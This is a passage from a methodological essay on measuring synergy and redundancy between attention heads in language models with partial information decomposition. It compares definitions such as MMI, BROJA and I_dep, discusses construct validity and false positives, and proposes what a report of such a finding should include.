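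Constructed test cases give limited help in choosing a measure. All the nonnegative definitions agree on the cases with accepted answers, such as the exclusive-or, so those cases can't distinguish between them. Where the definitions differ, the expected answer usually comes from the intuition in dispute. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) presents a distribution for which $I_{\min}$, MMI and BROJA give neither source any unique information, while other measures give zero or negative redundancy. It argues that the distribution should have both unique and redundant information, as its own new measure finds. But someone who accepts the decision-theoretic reasoning behind BROJA would reply that the two sources are equally useful for every decision, so neither has unique information.

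A test case is more useful when the claim a researcher wants to make determines the correct answer. MMI gives 1.474 bits of synergy between two unconnected heads, which can't be evidence that they work together. A researcher claiming that heads work together can therefore reject MMI for this target without settling the argument about the two-bit copy or what redundancy should mean in general.

For a claim about mechanism, the most convincing reason is that the measure predicts what interventions do. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) lists predictability as a scientific standard, alongside falsifiability and reproducibility, and judges that none of four common families of interpretability methods meets all three. One way to test predictions about pairs is the *necessity score* in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the share of performance that the model loses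 when a researcher ablates a set of components:

$$\text{necessity}=1-\frac{\text{performance after ablation}}{\text{performance of the intact model}}.$$

If two heads are synergistic and each scores 0.3 alone, they should score little more than 0.3 together. If a definition reliably ranks such pairs highest, that is some evidence that it measures joint action.

Ease of computation is the weakest reason for choosing a main measure. A model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs of heads, and solving an optimisation problem for every pair may take too long. But for Gaussian variables with a one-dimensional target, MMI and $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$ both have short formulas, and BROJA equals MMI, so computing time doesn't justify running MMI alone.

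### Construct validity

Psychologists face a similar problem when they ask whether a reasoning test measures reasoning, which is a question of *construct validity*. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of construct validity. For Borsboom, a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in scores. Messick and Kane ask whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from the scores. Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote first, define an attribute by its place in a *nomological network*, a web of expected relations to other attributes and to observations. Researchers then check whether the scores show those relations.

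Freiesleben favours Cronbach and Meehl's account for language models because it gives a word like "reasoning" a definite meaning without assuming that reasoning exists as a distinct thing inside the model. He advises researchers to draw up the nomological network before designing the test. Otherwise the test may cover only part of the attribute, a fault known as *construct underrepresentation*.

The same advice is useful for synergy. Borsboom's causal test would not help to choose a definition, because the values of MMI and $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$ both respond to real changes in the probabilities. A network of expectations could help. For the claim that certain heads integrate information, a researcher might write down in advance that:

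- synergy should nearly vanish when the two heads' recordings come from different prompts
- it should rise on prompts whose answers require combining two facts
- it should not simply follow how large or steady a head's output is
- removing one head of a high-scoring pair should do almost as much damage as removing both

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues write that their interventions "further validate synergy as a key metric". In one of these, they added noise to the quarter of heads ranked most synergistic. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell further than when they added noise to random heads, and it fell least when they added noise to the most redundant ones. They had a theoretical reason to expect this, since redundancy should protect against damage. But any measure that picks out important heads would pass the same test. It would also be circular to use the damage to validate the measure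 and then use the measure to explain the damage by synergy.

Choosing the definition by its results makes a false positive more likely. Suppose five definitions produce unrelated rankings of the heads, none related to the heads' importance. The chance that at least one ranking does more damage than 95% of random rankings is $1-0.95^5$, or 23%. Rankings from real definitions resemble one another, so the chance would be lower, but still above 5% unless they were identical. A researcher can avoid this by choosing the definition on one set of models and testing the finding on another.

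### What to report

| Item | For a finding about synergy between two heads |
|---|---|
| Claim | The sources, target, time step and measure of activity |
| Definition | The formula that the code computes, and the reason for choosing it |
| Estimator | Gaussian model or number of bins, bias correction, software version and solver |
| Definition-free quantities | The three mutual informations, the co-information and the maximum overlap |
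| Control | The same analysis on recordings from mismatched prompts |
| Rivals | Results under at least one definition that could disagree on these data |
| Reversal | The choice or value at which the verdict changes |
| Discarded runs | How many, what share of the total, and why |

A report needs to give more than the name of its measure. The synergistic-core study, for example, prints the formula for $I_{\min}$. The solver can also affect the result. Van Santen and colleagues tested the BROJA routine in the Python package *dit* on three groups of random distributions. It stopped more than 0.001 bits short of the correct value for 24%, 26% and 65% of the distributions in the respective groups, and the largest error was 0.21 bits. In 10% to 24% of cases it returned a negative part, although the parts of a BROJA decomposition cannot be negative.

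For two discrete sources, Van Santen and colleagues recommend reporting the co-information, its value in the pairwise model, the triadic part with its p-value, and the maximum overlap. The co-information isn't enough on its own because redundancy and synergy can cancel in it. In one of their examples, it is only +0.018 bits because the pairwise relations contribute 0.087 bits of net redundancy and a three-way relation contributes 0.069 bits of synergy. The maximum overlap is 0.288 bits, so redundancy could be anything from 0.018 to 0.306 bits. In a Gaussian model the triadic part is always zero, so the co-information and the maximum overlap are enough.

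Riedl and Rosas ask for a second redundancy measure from a different family, "able to disagree with the first". This is a good rule, but their example, an experiment with groups of AI agents, does not follow it well. The experiment used MMI and $I_{\min}$, which Liardi and colleagues place in the same tight cluster when they group 19 measures by their properties. Steadiness can also register as synergy under both measures, so the experiment's null model for steadiness protects the result more than the second measure does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* applies a similar principle to random seeds, recommending that researchers repeat the analysis with several seeds, separate the findings that hold under all of them from the rest, and report both groups.

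When definitions disagree, a researcher can often calculate where the verdict changes. Let $\lambda$ be a definition's position between zero overlap ($\lambda=0$) and maximum overlap ($\lambda=1$). For the two Gaussian pairs that MMI and $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$ rank in opposite orders, the synergy in bits is

$$S_A=0.082+0.126\lambda,\qquad S_B=0.260\lambda.$$

The two pairs are equally synergistic at $\lambda=0.61$, so the researcher can write that pair A is more synergistic unless one counts more than about 61% of the possible overlap as redundant. This assumes that a definition has the same $\lambda$ for both pairs, but $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$, for example, is at 0.34 for A and 0.15 for B. The report should therefore give both the crossing point and the values under named definitions.

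A report should include failed runs and the failure rate, as Mahale's study of circuits does. Mahale also made every reported number traceable to a configuration, a seed and a software environment, and wrote a script that checks the numbers in the manuscript against the stored results. The script catches copying errors but would not catch a wrong formula.

### Where the published guidance conflicts

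*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) is about interpretability in general. It begins with two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism behind the same behaviour. A third paper found that both were partly correct, but that differences in method made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers could post replications, negative results and criticisms at any time, and gradually turn the lessons into guidelines. They leave most of the guidelines to the community, but their early examples include running a method on null baselines and reporting negative cases.

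Lan and colleagues also want software that tracks the assumptions behind each claim and alerts people who follow the claim when an assumption fails. For example, Riedl and Rosas base some of their conjectures on the synergistic core. If a control showed that steady output explains the core, the software could flag those conjectures too. The platform had no active users when Lan and colleagues wrote, and they acknowledge that researchers currently get little credit for checking other people's work.

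The three sets of advice on information decomposition overlap a good deal but conflict on some points. Riedl and Rosas ask researchers to check that their software recovers the "known atoms" of four simple systems, including the AND gate. But the AND gate's atoms depend on the definition used. Van Santen and colleagues consider both 0 and 0.311 bits of redundancy defensible for that gate. In their appendix, Riedl and Rosas calculate its synergy as 0.311 bits under a definition based on privacy, whereas MMI, the measure in their main examples, gives 0.5 bits. Their check makes sense as a test of the code, in which researchers work out what their chosen definition should give for each system and confirm that the software returns it.

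To compare layers or models, Riedl and Rosas recommend dividing synergy by the total information or using ranks. But van Santen and colleagues say that a synergy fraction under MMI does not by itself support a claim of net synergy, triadic synergy or mechanism. Their argument is better, because dividing by the total leaves the disputed overlap in the numerator. A researcher can still report the fraction alongside the maximum overlap divided by the same total.

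A third difference is whether to report a second measure or the bounds. The bounds cover every possible answer from a nonnegative definition, so a second nonnegative measure shows only where one more definition falls between them. Measures that allow negative parts can fall outside the bounds. If a claim is meant to cover those measures too, one of them would be a more informative second measure than another nonnegative one.

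Lan and colleagues want such lists to be "Guides, not Doctrines". Riedl and Rosas take the same view of their 14 items, which they describe as questions that a researcher should be able to answer about a claim. They accept exceptions if the researcher gives a reason.

### One sentence in three versions

In their abstract, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues write that "middle layers exhibit synergistic processing while early and late layers rely on redundancy". The sentence doesn't name a definition of redundancy, and "rely on" suggests a mechanism. Here are three ways to rewrite it.

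| Status | Wording |
|---|---|
| Supported whichever definition is right | Disabling heads in the order of our ranking changed the model's next-token probabilities more than disabling them in random order. |
| Supported relative to one definition | With redundancy defined by MMI, activity measured by output size and one token per time step, middle-layer heads ranked higher on persistent synergy, relative to persistent redundancy, than heads in early and late layers. |
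| Unsupported | The middle layers integrate information from different heads, while the early and late layers duplicate it. |

The first version still holds if the definition changes, because it uses the ranking only as a list of heads, but it drops the word "synergy". To keep the word, the researchers could calculate the co-information between each pair's current and next states. If it were negative on average in the middle layers, they could write that pairs of heads there are, on average, net synergistic about their joint next state.

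The second version is long, and a journal editor might want to move the conditions to the next sentence. That would be fine as long as the abstract still names MMI. The second version also makes comparisons only within each model.

The third version could be true. To support it, the researchers would need at least the control with mismatched prompts, a comparison with a definition that does not count steadiness as synergy, and ablations of single heads and of pairs. The original sentence is closest to this version.

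### What the extra reporting costs

Most of the extra calculations take little computing time, because researchers can record the model's activity once and apply several formulas to the same recordings. If a rival definition needs a slow optimisation, they can run it on a random sample of pairs. With 2,000 pairs, they could estimate the share whose verdict changes to within roughly two percentage points if the pairs were independent. Many pairs have a head in common, so the estimate may be somewhat less precise.

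Length is a more serious problem, since few readers will study eight items for every result. The full values can go in an appendix, but the name of the definition and the point at which the conclusion reverses should appear next to the claim. Many people read only the abstract and won't see a qualification in the appendix.

Reporting results under rival definitions can also make readers too cautious. They may mistake a range from 0 to 0.260 bits for an error bar and conclude that the measurement was poor, even though every mutual information behind it was estimated precisely. Researchers should say that the range comes from the definitions and give the sampling error separately. They should also say which definitions suit the claim, so that readers don't doubt it because of an unsuitable one.

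Some useful claims have to be relative to a definition, and the researcher then has to argue for that definition. Requiring every claim to hold under every definition would be too strict. Under MMI, for example, the weaker of two sources never has any unique information, so nobody could claim that the weaker source contributes something of its own, whatever the data.

### One standard measure or several

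A single standard measure would make papers easier to compare and prevent researchers from choosing the definition that gives the result they want, but it would remove only one of their choices. In Mahale's circuit study, holding the evaluation metric fixed lowered the flip rate from 73% to 59%, and the metric was the most influential of the seven choices.

A standard measure can also spread a mistake. MMI is already close to being the standard for attention heads because it is the default in the software that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite. It doesn't suit a target made up of two heads' next states, but nobody had to justify using it for one. Researchers are more likely to notice such a problem when several measures are in use.

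In response to the objection that standards restrict research, Lan and colleagues argue that guidelines should cover only the minimum, that each needs a logical and empirical justification, and that the community should remove arbitrary ones. At present, a rule that everyone must report the formula their code computes would easily meet this standard, but a rule that everyone must use MMI would not. Lan and colleagues cite MIAME and GRADE as precedents, neither of which requires every study to measure the same quantity. MIAME, a standard for experiments that measure gene activity, specifies what researchers must report so that others can interpret and reproduce the experiment. GRADE is a framework from medicine for rating how certain the evidence is.

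For now, the better policy is to standardise the reporting and allow several measures. Each paper should still commit to a main measure in advance, because otherwise researchers would have more ways to find the result they hoped for.

Sharing data would do more for comparability than agreeing on a formula. If a study records one number per head per token, with 1,000 heads and 100 tokens, it has only 100,000 numbers to share per prompt. Other researchers could use them to run the mismatched-prompt control, calculate the bounds, or apply a definition proposed years later.
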